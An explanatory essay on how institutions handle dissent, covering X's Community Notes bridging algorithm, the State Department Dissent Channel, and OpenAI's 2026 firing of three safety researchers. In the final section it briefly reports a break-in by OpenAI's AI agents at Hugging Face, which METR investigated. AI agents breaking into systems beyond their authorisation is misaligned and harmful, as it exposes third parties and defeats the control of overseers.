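X's Community Notes scores contributions in a way that keeps a majority from outvoting everyone else. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) describes how X at first used a majority rule, under which about 84% of a note's raters had to call it helpful. In February 2022, X switched to a "bridging" rule, which rewards notes that appeal to people who usually disagree.

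The program predicts the rating that rater *u* gives note *n* as

rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here μ is a baseline and *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater tends to be. The *f* values place the rater and the note on a line of viewpoints, so their product is positive if the rater and note are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. X publishes a note if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40, and labels it "not helpful" if *i*ₙ is somewhat below zero.

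The program learns all the values from the ratings, without being told who is on which side. It does this by minimising the squared errors of its predictions plus a penalty for large values. According to *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026), the penalty weight on *i* is five times that on *f*, which encourages the program to attribute a rating to viewpoint before attributing it to the note's helpfulness.

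Suppose the thermostat company used this rule for notes about the launch. Ninety raters usually side with the sales department (*f* = −1) and ten with the engineers (*f* = 1). To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that μ is 0.4, that everybody is equally generous, that nobody chooses "somewhat helpful" and that there are no penalties. Then *i*ₙ is the midpoint between the two camps' average ratings, minus 0.4:

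| Note | Sales camp | Engineers' camp | All 100 raters | *i*ₙ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summary of the test log | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Attack on the engineers | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Technician's warning | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.30 |

The majority rule would publish both the summary and the attack and rank the attack higher. The bridging rule would publish only the summary. If another 900 people from the sales camp praised the attack, its average would rise to 0.99 but its *i*ₙ would still be 0.20, so the one-sided campaign would not get it published.

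The rule also gives a small camp a veto. If all ten raters on the engineers' side rejected the summary, its *i*ₙ would fall to 0.05 and it would stay hidden. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2025 simulation by Truong and colleagues in which small coordinated groups could manipulate which notes appeared.

The bridging rule doesn't protect a dissenter whom every side rejects. Both camps want to launch, and neither can hear what is wrong with the relay, so the technician's warning gets the worst score of the three. On X, such a dissenter could have a note hidden and also lose the right to submit new ones. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this happens when at least three of a writer's last five notes were labelled "not helpful". A forum could use bridging to decide what to promote, but it shouldn't treat a low score as a reason to delete.

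The evidence on how the rule changed people's behaviour is mixed. Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the switch. A measure of how cleanly contributors split into two opposing camps fell from 0.74 to 0.65, but the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%. Ten independent evaluators also judged 160 of the notes. Those written after the switch scored higher on average, 28.8 against 15.5, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.155).

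Alimohammadi and colleagues studied another change. In September 2022, X began scoring raters by whether their ratings matched a note's eventual status, and required new contributors to reach a minimum score before they could write notes. The share of raters in the minority camp then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people who rated notes before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

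Alimohammadi and colleagues see this as conformity, but people who had become fairer to the other side would produce the same pattern, and Bertani and colleagues treat a similar decline in polarisation as good news. Better evidence for conformity is that raters in the minority camp also moved away from controversial notes, whose share of their ratings fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. People trying to protect their scores would probably do this, though neither study was a controlled experiment.

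The proposed alternative gives more weight to raters whose behaviour is predictable, whether or not they agree with the result. A rater's weight is 1/σᵤ², where σᵤ² is the average squared difference between their ratings and the program's predictions. This weighting reduced the average prediction error by 5.7%. Consistent dissenters keep their influence, but so do partisans who reject every note from the other side, whose ratings are also highly predictable.

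Placing viewpoints on a single line may also be too simple. When Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings, they found a second dimension of disagreement, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. A note can therefore appeal to both left and right and still go unpublished because people disagree about whether to trust a health agency.

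Adding the second line to the model would show who supports these notes, but it wouldn't publish them by itself, because their *i*ₙ stays low. X would still have to decide which divisions a note needs to bridge. Some of the notes may also just be less helpful.

Bridging is slow too. Bertani and colleagues cite findings that only about 13% of posts with notes ever display one, and that notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post, when most of the reposting is over. The thermostat team probably has too few people to use bridging at all, since it relies on many ratings from each side.

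### Protecting dissent without scoring it

An organisation can also guarantee dissenters a hearing without measuring how good their dissent is. For more than 50 years, the US State Department's Dissent Channel has let employees send objections to foreign policy directly to the department's leaders. *The State Department Dissent Channel*, by Berndt and Holzer, traces the channel to the Vietnam War. In 1970, more than 50 diplomats signed a letter opposing the invasion of Cambodia, and President Nixon phoned a senior official to demand that the department fire them. The department didn't fire them, and the next year it established a right to dissent.

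Supervisors can't stop or alter a message sent through the State Department's Dissent Channel (The Foreign Service Journal, 2011). The department's Policy Planning Staff has two working days to acknowledge a message and 30 to 60 working days to send a substantive reply (Congressional Research Service, 2017). An older edition of the department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* restricted the channel to substantive questions of foreign policy and required staff to protect dissenters' identities. Under the current manual, employees may use the channel "without fear of pressure or penalty".

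Dissenters don't need a high score to get a reply, so they have no score to game. Replying on these terms is practical partly because there are few messages. Berndt and Holzer report an average of almost nine a year between 1972 and 2017, with a record of 33 in 1977. A forum with thousands of comments a day couldn't promise a considered reply to each, but it could let every member demand one or two a year, an allowance the courteous questioner would quickly use up.

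It is hard to tell how much the channel changes policy. US consulate staff in Dhaka sent what is often called its first message in April 1971, urging Nixon's administration to intervene against the Pakistani army's violence in what is now Bangladesh, but the policy didn't change. Berndt, a State Department historian, and Holzer, who used to oversee the channel, say that messages do influence later decisions, but outsiders can't check because recent messages are classified. *Stifling Dissent*, a review of dissent channels at six federal agencies by the watchdog group POGO, found few public success stories. Many employees called the channels a waste of time and said they feared retaliation.

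In March 2025, ten Foreign Service officers sent a cable through the channel opposing the dismantling of USAID, the US foreign aid agency, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). The American Foreign Service Association (AFSA), which represents US diplomats, later gave them its William R. Rivkin Award for constructive dissent. The speech in the USAID Alumni Association's *Rivkin Award Presentation 2025* (2025) acknowledged that the cable may not have achieved what the officers wanted, but said that getting the desired result isn't always the only purpose of dissent.

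The rules also can't ensure that the person who answers is open to persuasion. IBTimes UK's *Trump's State Department Hit by Exodus of Six Senior Officials Since October* (2026) reports that Jeremy Lewin, who had been involved in dismantling USAID, was the director of policy planning until late October 2026. A diplomat who objected to the USAID cuts while Lewin held that post would have been writing to the office of someone who had helped make them.

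Formal protection may also do little if people don't trust it. Heckman (2026), in *Shrinking diplomatic workforce fears career expertise being sidelined by political leadership*, reports that about 97% of respondents to an AFSA survey said morale at their workplace had declined. In a post by The Steady State (2026), the former ambassador Bob Cekuta says diplomats are now afraid to tell Washington the truth. Unhappy diplomats may have been more likely to answer the survey, and low morale isn't the same as fear. Still, neither report suggests that the manual's promise is enough.

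The American Foreign Service Association (AFSA) offers four awards for constructive dissent each year. Many of them go to people who argued for a change in ordinary memos and meetings, since AFSA doesn't receive Dissent Channel messages. The awards seem unlikely to encourage manufactured contrarianism, as any prize for dissent could, because a diplomat has a small chance of winning and may have a career to lose. It also helps that the diplomats' own association, not the State Department, chooses the winners. The award can't have influenced George Messersmith's warnings to Washington about the Nazis in 1933, because AFSA honored him posthumously, as part of a group, in 2025.

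The awards still favour diplomatic dissenters. AFSA's *Awards and Honors* describes constructive dissent as speaking up "through the right channels", and Holzer advises dissenters to collect allies and demonstrate their loyalty to the group. That's good advice for persuading a Secretary of State, but someone who dissents rudely, like the person who wrote the warning about overheating, probably wouldn't win an award.

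### Changing the setting

Some philosophers would put less effort into classifying dissent and more into changing the conditions that make bad dissent harmful. De Melo-Martín and Intemann argue that even a reliable test for bad dissent would not settle how to respond to it, since banning it, rebutting it and discrediting the dissenters all have serious drawbacks. They would rather address the reasons people distrust science, such as misconduct and the commercialisation of academic research. Elliott describes a similar argument by Maya Goldenberg, who thinks vaccine hesitancy comes from poor relations between scientists and the public and should not be treated as a war on science.

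The thermostat company could do something similar by letting everyone read the test log, having test engineers report to someone other than the product manager, and ending bonuses for launching on time. The rude warning would then matter less, because the team could see the nine overheated units for itself. False claims would also do less damage if anyone could check them.

Elliott objects that building trust takes years, while journalists and officials have to decide now which dissenters to listen to. He suggests identifying the value judgments in a dispute and dealing with them openly. The thermostat team could ask separately how many units will overheat and how many overheating units would be acceptable, and decide who should have a say in the second question. That would help two honest sides understand each other, but the team still wouldn't know whether somebody is acting in bad faith.

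### Who applies the label

The people who decide whether dissent is acceptable are often the ones it criticises. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, shows why outsiders may find such a decision hard to assess. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story from 9 October, gives both sides' accounts.

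OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers accuse the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit the company had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents at another company, Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. It also said the researchers feared that the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

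OpenAI says in its full statement, included in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the breach went beyond what the letter describes and that the company is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. But Korbak wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that nobody told him what he had said or done wrong, or put anything in writing.

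The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have good evidence that it can't publish without revealing more sensitive information, and it says it generally keeps employment matters private. Or it may have used its confidentiality rule to get rid of critics. Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while raising a concern the company needs to hear.

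Even if OpenAI is right, its remaining employees can't see the evidence, and some may decide it's safer to keep quiet. A reviewer who doesn't report to the people being criticized could reduce this problem by examining the evidence in confidence, hearing both sides and giving the employees specific reasons in writing. The reviewer could then publish how often they had overruled the company, which would help other employees judge whether to trust the process.
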